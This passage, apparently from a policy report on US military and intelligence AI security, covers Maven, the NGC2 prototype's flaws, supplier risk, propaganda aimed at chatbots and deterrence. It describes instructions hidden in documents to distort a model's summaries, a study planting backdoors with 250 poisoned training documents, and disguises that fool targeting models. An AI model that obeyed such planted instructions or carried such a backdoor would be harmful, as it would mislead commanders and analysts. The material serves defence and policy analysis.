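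The number of staff Maven saves is a rough measure of how much the military depends on it. CSIS cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If Maven failed and those 20 people went back to the old methods, they could do about 1 per cent of the work. Keeping another 180 people trained in the old methods would raise this to 10 per cent, but their salaries are a cost of using AI that isn't included in its purchase price.

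Each new Maven user account also gives attackers another possible way in. Maven had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. A year later it had more than 50,000, according to Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's AI chief.

### From the sensor to the decision

A rival can interfere at every step between a sensor and a commander's decision.

| Step | What a rival could do | What the commander might notice |
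|---|---|---|
| Sensors collect images and signals | Disguise real equipment or display fakes | Nothing, unless another sensor disagrees |
| AI models label possible targets | Plant misleading material in the training data | Nothing in routine tests |
| A language model summarises reports | Hide instructions in a document it reads | A plausible but wrong summary |
| Suppliers update the software | Compromise one of the suppliers | Nothing, or odd behaviour in one application |
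| Networks carry data and orders | Jam or cut the links | Blank or outdated screens |
| Data centres run the models | Bomb or disable them | The service stops |

The last two attacks are obvious, so staff know to switch to a backup. The others can do more harm because the screens still look normal and commanders keep acting on what they see.

Attackers can sometimes deceive the image-recognition models that interpret sensor data very cheaply. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* describes a US Army Research Laboratory demonstration in which stickers on vehicles stopped AI from recognising the vehicles as military targets in both towns and forests.

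A small loss of accuracy can be expensive. Suppose an enemy has 100 missile launchers, and disguises raise the share that the AI misses from 10 to 30 per cent. The AI still finds most of the launchers, but three times as many survive. If each of the 20 extra launchers fires five missiles, and the defender uses two $4 million interceptors against each missile, the disguises cost the defender $800 million in interceptors. A more reliable model could therefore be a good substitute for some missile defence.

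Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder, because a pattern that fools a camera does not fool a radar. Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. Multiple sources help against disguises only if the system flags disagreements between them instead of relying on the source with the highest apparent confidence.

Hidden instructions in documents are a particular problem for armed forces because, unlike a bank, they can't refuse files from strangers. Military staff need to read captured and intercepted documents written by the enemy. Maven lets users upload documents for its language model to analyse, and it also uses a language model to help decide which intelligence the United States can share with allies. An injected instruction might make the model distort a summary or recommend releasing a secret. The damage is much smaller if a person has to approve any release.

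**Networks and computing.** During an Army exercise in California in July 2026, connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of a new command system. Others had kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. The maps would also have been useful if an enemy had caused the failure.

Stanley told Congress that Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres showed that adversaries want to control "the means of AI production". As one response, the Pentagon plans container-sized data centres for its AI arsenal that can work without outside connections and are easy to replace. They would keep some AI available if an enemy destroyed a large site, but each would also hold models and data near the front, where an enemy could capture them.

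American officers still approve strikes, but 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers working at once, day and night, would have about 14 minutes for each target. That may be enough to notice an absurd recommendation, but probably not to trace a subtle error back through several sensors and models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also warns that people tend to defer to a model that gives precise coordinates and a ranked list of targets.

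Terrible errors can happen in a military campaign without sabotage, so investigators could easily mistake an enemy's tampering with an AI system for another such error, unless they had records of what each model received and recommended. On the first day of the war, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. It is not clear from public accounts whether AI contributed.

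### How many documents does it take to plant a backdoor?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few malicious documents can harm a language model despite the large amount of other text in its training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the learned numbers that include the weights.

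The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained larger models on more clean text, as developers usually do, and repeated every combination three times.

With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, while 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for the largest models would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

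The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning is closer to what armed forces do when they adapt a commercial model to their own work. They may also find the smaller dataset easier to protect, because they can check who supplied each part of it.

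The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make Maven overlook a missile launcher. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour to teach, and frontier models are far larger than those tested. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. An attacker would also need to get the documents into the right training data and later get the trigger into the model's input.

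The experiment undermines the idea that a huge training set protects a model by itself. Routine tests won't reveal a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger, so armed forces should also keep records of where their data came from and compare the answers of models from different developers. Such models are less likely to share a backdoor, though they could if their developers collected the same poisoned web pages.

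### What the Army found in its own prototype

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Anduril had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote an internal memo saying that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk". An adversary might gain lasting access to it without anyone being able to tell. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) lists the main problems:

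- Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their security clearance.
- The system kept no record of what users did.
- It ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

Pomerleau writes in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

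These flaws are failures of access control, record-keeping and software testing, which ordinary network security already covers. But AI can make them worse. A curious user might need weeks to search thousands of secret files, while a language model with access to all of them could summarise the important ones in minutes.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the memo was part of a process for ranking and fixing vulnerabilities. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports a complaint that officials should have discussed their concerns instead of writing them down.

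The Army's reply is partly reasonable, since an eight-week-old prototype is bound to have flaws and the Army's own staff found these before any unit used it in war. But the complaint about putting the flaws in writing is misguided, because later officials can check the repairs against a memo and Congress can ask to see it. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft defence law would withhold half of the programme's development money until the Army met certain conditions.

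Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the Army was scanning each application before and during use, and had turned away suppliers that could not meet its security requirements. In one test, monitoring software detected an application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it. If these measures work as officials describe, they address several of Chiulli's main complaints.

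Security controls also have to be usable in combat. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the suppliers replace this with a single login and further checks in the background. Soldiers will find ways around a control that slows them down under fire, so the change may have improved security as well as speed.

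NGC2 remains exposed to its suppliers because it combines more than 40 applications from over 60 companies. If each company independently had a 1 per cent chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 45 per cent. Scanning code can't eliminate that risk, so the Army needs to limit what a compromised application can reach.

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) adds that an official report on a test early in the year deferred two important subjects, the system's vulnerabilities and its performance on damaged or jammed networks. The Army may have covered some of this at its July exercise. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it had already announced in June that Anduril would lead work on the common data layer, the first major award beyond the prototype.

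The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. Equipping the first division costs over $1 billion, so equipping 11 at that price would cost more than $11 billion. If they all use the same data layer, a flaw in it could affect all of them. Fixing a flaw now means updating one or two divisions, but by 2032 it might mean updating all 11, some of them possibly at war.

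### Is it riskier to wait or to hurry?

The Pentagon's leaders have been clear that they prefer speed. The Department of War (2026) published an AI strategy in January that tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend. The strategy has two rules that bear directly on security:

- AI suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release. This is a "primary procurement criterion".
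- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Testing and security approvals are among the "blockers" that the strategy wants to eliminate.

There is a good historical case for deploying military AI quickly. In 1940 many French tanks were as well armed and armoured as German ones, but most had no radio, so their crews could not react as quickly. Maven's record also supports moving quickly. An army that spent two years testing a targeting system while a rival used one could lose before it finished the tests. Updates can also improve security, since a newer model may resist attacks that worked on the old one.

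The German example also shows the danger of relying on an insecure system. The fast German advance depended on radio messages encrypted with Enigma machines, and British codebreakers learned to read many of those messages. Germany gained a great deal from radio at first, but because it trusted the encryption for too long, it gave its enemies years of intelligence.

A simple calculation helps show when extra testing is worthwhile. Suppose each new model serves for six months and makes a force 6 per cent more effective than the previous model. Testing it for another 30 days would give up a sixth of that gain, or 1 per cent on average over the six months. Suppose also that an enemy exploiting a hidden flaw would make the force 50 per cent less effective. The extra month is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an exploit by about 2 percentage points. If the worst flaw would reduce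 effectiveness by only 1 per cent, no realistic test would justify the delay.

The deadline should depend on what the model does. The public strategy sets the same 30-day limit for a tool that drafts travel claims, where it seems sensible, and for one that ranks targets, where it seems much too rigid. When the military needs a new model quickly, it could run it alongside the old one for a few weeks and compare their recommendations before acting on the new model's recommendations alone.

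NSPM-11, the White House directive of June 2026, puts more weight on assurance, making it one of four pillars alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A robust system keeps working in unexpected conditions, and a steerable one lets users shape its behaviour to fit their goals. Officials had until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House also wants a test range for such systems, if Congress funds it.

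The directive names officials to write the testing methods and the assurance strategy, but no single office has to answer for the results. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore only partly right to argue that it doesn't say which office is responsible for assurance. They are right that it directs no money to assurance, although a presidential directive can't fund either assurance or adoption without Congress.

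Buyers, suppliers and deadlines are already driving adoption, while assurance depends on test staff and equipment that somebody has to fund separately. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, defends the directive for treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements, but wants Congress to write them into law and fund independent evaluation.

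Removing barriers doesn't guarantee speed either. The January strategy called for first demonstrations of its seven priority projects within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and has not said how the projects are going. They argue that operators avoid tools whose weaknesses nobody has studied, so skipping tests may slow adoption even when it speeds up delivery.

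### When the supplier is the risk

A commander can also lose an AI system because its supplier withdraws it or the government bans it. NSPM-11 is meant to prevent withdrawal by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

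The rule makes sense for a targeting system, but it is hard to combine with rapid updates because every new model is a material change by the supplier. The government has to understand what is different before it can knowingly approve a change, and 30 days may be too short for that. Keeping a tested older version ready to run would help, since staff could return to it if an update went wrong or a supplier withdrew.

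The rule also reflects a dispute with Anthropic, whose contract barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, drawing on the appeals court's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demands that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February |
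| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 28 February | The war with Iran begins, with Claude running in Maven |
| 3 March | Hegseth determines that using Claude is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a company should not be able to decide during a war which lawful missions its software supports. The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the claim that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk.

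A federal court in California had ruled differently in August, finding that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Because the two cases involve different laws, one ruling does not automatically cancel the other.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

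Whoever is right in law, the dispute exposed a serious planning weakness. The Pentagon had only one supplier of frontier models on its classified networks, so it could not quickly replace Claude when the relationship broke down. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Planners can prepare for a limit known to both sides by reading the contract, but guarding against secret sabotage requires technical checks on the model and its updates.

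In May the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. This should make AI more reliably available. If each supplier had a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable in a crisis, and the failures were independent, two interchangeable suppliers would both be unavailable in only one crisis in 400. But several of the eight are best known for chips or cloud services, so the agreements don't provide eight independent models. CSIS also found it unclear which of the companies' models, if any, would run in Maven.

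More suppliers also give spies more ways in. If each of the eight had a 5 per cent chance of employing a spy who could tamper with its military products, there would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one did. There would also be more to test. If every company released three new models a year, officials would have to evaluate 24. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its testing, workforce or legal staff to match the longer list of suppliers. Two or three well-tested models that can replace one another would probably serve commanders better than eight that nobody has examined closely.

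*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon about incidents such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours, and about serious vulnerabilities within seven days. They would also have to disclose who has access to their weights. Because the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, the proposal would be more reliable at revealing weak protection than at fixing it. Still, reports cost little compared with a new weapon, and a commander who knows within three days that a rival may have a model's weights can stop relying on that model for the most sensitive work.

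### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese military writers describe many of the same weaknesses in their own forces. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. The writers expected AI to be central to future wars but doubted that China was ready. They worried about poor data, inadequate sensors and networks, and whether commanders could trust the results. They also worried that an enemy could attack the systems.

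China is short of data partly because it has not fought a major war since 1979. The Pentagon's January strategy lists two decades of combat data among America's main advantages. A Chinese model trained mostly on exercises and simulations may be easier to fool with a disguise or tactic that was not in its training data.

Chinese strategists have also thought a good deal about attacking command systems. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 RAND study describes a Chinese doctrine that treats war as a contest between whole systems and aims to paralyse an enemy's networks and command rather than destroy all its forces. A military with that doctrine would expect its own command systems to be targeted and would see Maven as an attractive target.

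These articles are imperfect evidence because researchers may exaggerate problems to win funding, and the most sensitive assessments are secret. The review is also more than two years old, and Chinese AI has improved a great deal since. But if the articles are broadly right, an attack on military AI would harm China's command system less than America's, because China's depends on AI less. So if American planners threaten to disrupt Chinese military AI to deter an attack on Maven, they can't assume the disruption would do as much harm as the attack. The gap in dependence will narrow as China adopts more AI.

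## How can rivals attack AI systems used for intelligence?

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read, so they increasingly let AI decide what an analyst sees first. A rival that can influence what the AI puts first may be able to hide something without breaking into any computer. An agency may take years to learn that its AI overlooked a weapons programme, whereas a commander who strikes a decoy usually finds out within days.

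### What agencies use AI for now

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, uses Maven to search them. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the models find objects and direct analysts to unusual activity almost immediately. MeriTalk (2025) quotes Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, on using AI to sift millions of detections a day.

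Some of the results reach readers without any human editing. By June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, NGA had a standard label to warn commanders and the president that such a report has "not been touched by human hands".

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report may be the first produced with no human involvement, but NGA's label suggests it was only the CIA's first. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis wants AI to help draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards, while analysts do the thinking. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents.

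The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its analysts search huge stores of data. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that one NSA official expects tasks that take days or weeks to become "much faster". Language models can also translate and summarise foreign documents. An analyst may have to spend ten minutes rereading a clumsy translation, but nobody may ever read a document that a filter wrongly discards.

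### Deception: shaping what the AI sees

Rivals can deceive AI systems with methods that also work on people, such as the dummy equipment and double agents Britain used in 1944 to persuade Germany that the main invasion of France would come at Calais. They can also use disguises that would not fool a person, such as the stickers that hid vehicles from the US Army's image-recognition models, and publish false claims online for AI systems to find.

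The Pravda network is a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2025, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, conclude that the network is meant to influence AI answers rather than human readers.

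Their audit for NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Other tests suggest that the problem is smaller or depends heavily on the question. These include *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and two later NewsGuard audits, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) and *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026).

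| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 450 answers from ten chatbots | 33% repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 answers from four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 20 answers from Claude to ordinary questions about pro-Kremlin claims | 15% repeated a false claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions to each of six chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk the claim fully |
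| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | Ten pro-China claims, put to 11 AI tools | 24% repeated a false claim in English, 33% in Mandarin |

The 33 per cent figure probably overstates the network's influence. About 150 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to Pravda stories, according to Daly's *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots*. The chatbots may have picked up many of the claims elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and that it failed to distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

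Their own 5 per cent figure has weaknesses too. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, and three of the questions were about claims that reputable news outlets had widely debunked. The 15 per cent figure for Claude is even less certain, because it is based on three errors in 20 answers, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the problem to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources are scarce, rather than to successful manipulation. Nearly all the Pravda links in their test appeared in answers to very specific questions. This is much more reassuring for ordinary users than for an intelligence agency, whose analysts often ask very specific questions about places with no free press. A rival could also create a void by silencing local journalists and then fill it with its own articles.

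*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that AI systems gave less factual answers when they retrieved material from state outlets, especially those aimed at foreigners. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots in five languages on the war in Ukraine. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to manipulative ones, dev.ua reports. An analyst who already believes a false story may therefore word questions in a way that gets more support for it.

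Still, the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine, and NPR found that chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. If an agency banned chatbots and its analysts went back to web searches, they might be easier to deceive.

Developers can remove known propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. But the network can publish elsewhere. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's social media posts. An intelligence agency also needs to read propaganda to know what a rival wants people to believe, so it should label propaganda rather than delete it.

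These audits tested public chatbots on news stories. Classified tools also use satellite images and intercepted calls, which a rival can't influence by publishing web pages. The rival would have to stage a phone call or build a dummy missile, which costs more but may be more convincing.

### Exposure: one break-in, many files

An AI assistant is most useful when it can search all of an agency's files, but that access also makes it a better target. Suppose 50 teams keep separate files, each set worth $100 million to a rival, and the rival has a 2 per cent chance each year of breaking into each team's system. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If one assistant can read all the files and has the same yearly chance of being broken into, the expected loss is the same.

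Connecting the files to a shared assistant raises the value of a successful break-in from $100 million to $5 billion, so the rival has good reason to try harder. If the extra effort raised its chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected loss would be $500 million a year. A shared assistant isn't always a mistake, because the agency could concentrate its guards on one system, but it needs to pay for the extra protection before it connects the files.

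Training a model on secret reports also puts them at risk, because language models can memorise parts of their training data and someone who stole the model might recover some of the text. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA was starting to train the best industry models on its own reporting. It is usually safer to keep secrets in files that the model searches when needed, because the system can then check whether each user is allowed to see each file.

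### Insight: learning what the AI will miss

A rival that knows how an AI filters material can get the filter to discard important material. Suppose a model searches satellite images for launchers, and one in ten disguises hides a launcher from it. A rival without access to the model has to test disguises on real launchers, and may lose one each time a disguise fails. With a copy of the model, it could test 20 disguises on a computer and would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. It could then use that disguise on every launcher.

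The model would miss nearly all the disguised targets, while its score on the agency's own tests stayed the same. Disguises that work in a simulation may fail outdoors, which would reduce the rival's advantage. The rival might not need to break into the agency's systems to get a similar model. If the agency had adapted a commercial model, the rival could experiment on the public version or a stolen copy.

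Rivals can also learn from records of what analysts ask. In November 2026 the CIA, NGA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of a system that analyses public information. In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that seeing analysts' searches would reveal American "intelligence priorities and blind spots". Questions to an AI assistant may reveal more than ordinary searches. Searching for a port's name shows interest in the port, but asking whether the crane delivered there in May could lift a 20-tonne missile also shows what the analyst already knows.

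Investigators do not know who was responsible for the breach. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that the hackers are believed to have used Artex, an AI hacking tool released by a Chinese engineer, and that some people familiar with the case saw this as a sign of Chinese involvement. It is a weak sign because Artex has been publicly available since July.

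### Letting AI help decide what is secret

In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI to manage classification, which determines who may see sensitive information. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a small version of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) is due to start within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made.

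An Air Force notice describes high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages in the present system. At 200 pages per person per day, reviewing the backlog would take about 3,200 person-years. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thinks that automation could reduce mistakes and that most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. Marking too much as secret can also keep allies from getting information they need in a war.

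But even a very accurate system would make many mistakes at this scale. If it under-classified one page in 10,000, it would expose 14,000 pages of the backlog. Human reviewers may make more mistakes, but theirs are probably more scattered. If ACME regularly under-classified maintenance records, for example, a rival that noticed could read those first. Wallin warns that a rival could also infer a secret from several harmless pieces, or obtain it from an ally with weaker security.

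The reference would also be valuable to spies, who could use a list of what the Pentagon considers secret to decide what to look for. The Pentagon should therefore protect the reference at least as well as the most sensitive programmes it covers. The trial should also measure which kinds of mistakes ACME makes, as well as how many.

### Vetting researchers' ties to China

The Pentagon also plans to use AI to screen the academics it funds. Its inspector general found that two overseers were not enough to vet 27,000 research awards for ties to China and other adversaries. Reviewing every award in one year would leave the two about eight minutes for each. Experts warn that AI could mask real espionage if people do not make the final judgement (Sternstein, 2026: *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*).

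False alarms could help a spy escape detection. Suppose 27 of the awards involve a spy, and the AI catches 90 per cent of spies but flags 5 per cent of innocent researchers. It would flag about 24 spies and 1,350 innocent people, so fewer than 2 per cent of its warnings would be correct. If each case took a day to investigate, two people would need about three years to finish, and under pressure to go faster, they could easily clear a real spy.

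A spy could also learn what the AI looks for. Pentagon rules do not allow officials to refuse funding merely because a researcher has written a paper with someone in China. Officials must assess outside funding and affiliations, which the researcher discloses. A spy could avoid joint papers and hide foreign payments, so the AI would find an honest professor's foreign ties more easily. A rival might even publish a false page listing a talented American engineer as a member of a Chinese military laboratory, hoping the screening would lead officials to deny the engineer a grant.

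Wrong accusations have happened without AI. Under the first Trump administration's "China Initiative", prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the Pentagon agency that vets people for security clearances, says automated tools are extremely useful for finding patterns in large datasets, but he wants human analysts to assess context and intent.

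That requires more than two analysts. Hiring twenty more at $200,000 a year each would cost $4 million a year, the price assumed earlier for one Patriot-type interceptor. The larger team could investigate all the flagged cases in under four months. The extra spending looks like good value even if it stops only one serious theft of military research.

### What the defences cost in speed

| Defence | What it does best | Main weakness | Cost in speed |
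|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Keep hackers away from secrets | Staff may import planted material | New data and models arrive later |
| Limited access | Reduces what one break-in exposes | A spy may have the right permissions | Analysts wait for permission and may miss connections |
| Human checks | Catch implausible claims | People see only what the AI passes on | Often the slowest step |
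| Several independent models | Make one model's blind spots less useful to a rival | All the models may read the same false source | Little, unless the models disagree |

The November breach did not reach classified networks. This is some evidence that separation works, although nobody has said publicly whether the hackers tried to reach them. Bernstein points out that systems for analysing public information have to stay connected to the internet. For sensitive subjects, an agency could copy large parts of the web onto an isolated network and search the copy there. The copy would be hours or days old, but outsiders could not see the searches.

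Limiting access has often caused problems. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that agencies failed to prevent them partly because they did not share what they knew. As a reasonable compromise, an AI assistant could tell an analyst that another team has relevant files and whom to ask, without revealing the contents. Even that would reveal too much about the most sensitive files, such as those that identify human spies.

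Human checks should include some of what the AI discards. Suppose a model rejects a million images a day, 50 of which show a disguised launcher that a person would recognise. If analysts looked at one rejected image in every thousand, chosen at random, they would have a 78 per cent chance of finding a launcher within 30 days. Two analysts could do this by checking 500 images each per day, without delaying anyone else's work. Because the images are chosen at random, a rival could not avoid the check by studying the model.

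Using several models adds more expense than delay. Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several vendors so that no single company can constrain its work, and GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* quotes an NSA official who wants "access to all models". But models that draw on the same web pages can make the same mistakes. In 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated an invented story about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, and several linked to Pravda sites as their source (Euronews, 2025). Analysts should therefore check whether the models' sources trace back to one original, not just whether the models agree.

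An agency can use fewer defences for tasks where mistakes matter less. A rough translation of a newspaper can go straight to an analyst, but a second model should check a warning of an imminent attack, and a person should check the original evidence, even if this takes an hour. When a decision can't wait that long, the agency should tell the reader which checks it skipped.

### What outsiders can't find out

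Agencies have not published how often their classified tools miss something important, or what share of AI-written reports are wrong. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which models ACME will use, and it is unclear what the hackers obtained in November. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a rival fooling an intelligence agency's AI. It may never have happened, but an agency that discovered it had been fooled would have good reason to keep quiet, and a successful deception might go undetected.

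An agency could test its defenses by having a small team slip forged documents and images of disguised vehicles into the incoming material, then count how many the AI and the analysts caught. Publishing the results would show rivals which tricks work, so the agency should report them in secret to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence. The public would then have to rely on those committees to judge whether the agency spends enough on protecting its AI.

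## Can the threat of retaliation replace some of the defence?

Every defence described so far takes money or time before anyone attacks, whereas a threat to retaliate takes almost none of either unless a rival ignores it. Planners therefore have good reason to ask whether threats could replace some of these defences.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, for example with isolated networks, air defence or spare data centres. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens the attacker with a loss greater than its likely gain. The punishment could be sanctions, a cyber attack or missiles.

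Threatening retaliation is attractive because a government that already has submarines, bombers and hackers could try to extend their protection to AI just by announcing it. The same submarine can deter attacks on both a port and a distant data centre, whereas an interceptor that guards the port can't also guard the data centre.

### How strong does the threat have to be?

Suppose a stolen model would be worth V to a rival, an attempt to steal it costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and there is a probability *q* that the victim identifies the rival and imposes a punishment costing R. The attempt is worthwhile for the rival if:

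*p*V − *c* > *q*R

Suppose *V* is $10 billion, *c* is $1 billion and *q* is 20 per cent. The chances of theft in the table come from the earlier example of an AI company.

| Extra security | Chance of theft | Rival's expected gain before punishment | Punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| $250 million | 15% | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $500 million | 10% | Nothing | None |

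Some security makes the threat more believable because it reduces the punishment needed from $10 billion to $2.5 billion, which is easier to carry out. In this example, $500 million of security makes the threat unnecessary. But if the model were worth $30 billion to the rival, the same security would leave the rival with an expected gain of $2 billion, and deterrence would again take a $10 billion punishment.

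The chance of punishment, *q*, matters as much as its size. If better monitoring raised *q* from 20 to 40 per cent, half the punishment would be enough. Threats don't deter a thief who expects to leave no trace, so they can't replace the part of security that detects intruders.

Existing forces may also lose some of their power to deter. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. Ten years of research would then produce as much progress as a century at the old rate, while navies keep their submarines for decades. The scenario is speculative, and none of the national security experts interviewed for the paper felt able to predict how AI will change security. Still, planners shouldn't assume that today's forces will protect AI indefinitely.

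### Why did experts rank a deterrence strategy first?

In the expert study by Gekker and colleagues, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI ranked first for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The scores don't record the experts' reasons, but Gekker and colleagues argue that a rival that sees no declared consequences may conclude that stealing or sabotaging American AI carries little risk. If the United States then improvises a response, it risks escalation without having had the deterrent benefit of a warning. A strategy would need officials' time rather than new technology, but no office is currently responsible for writing one.

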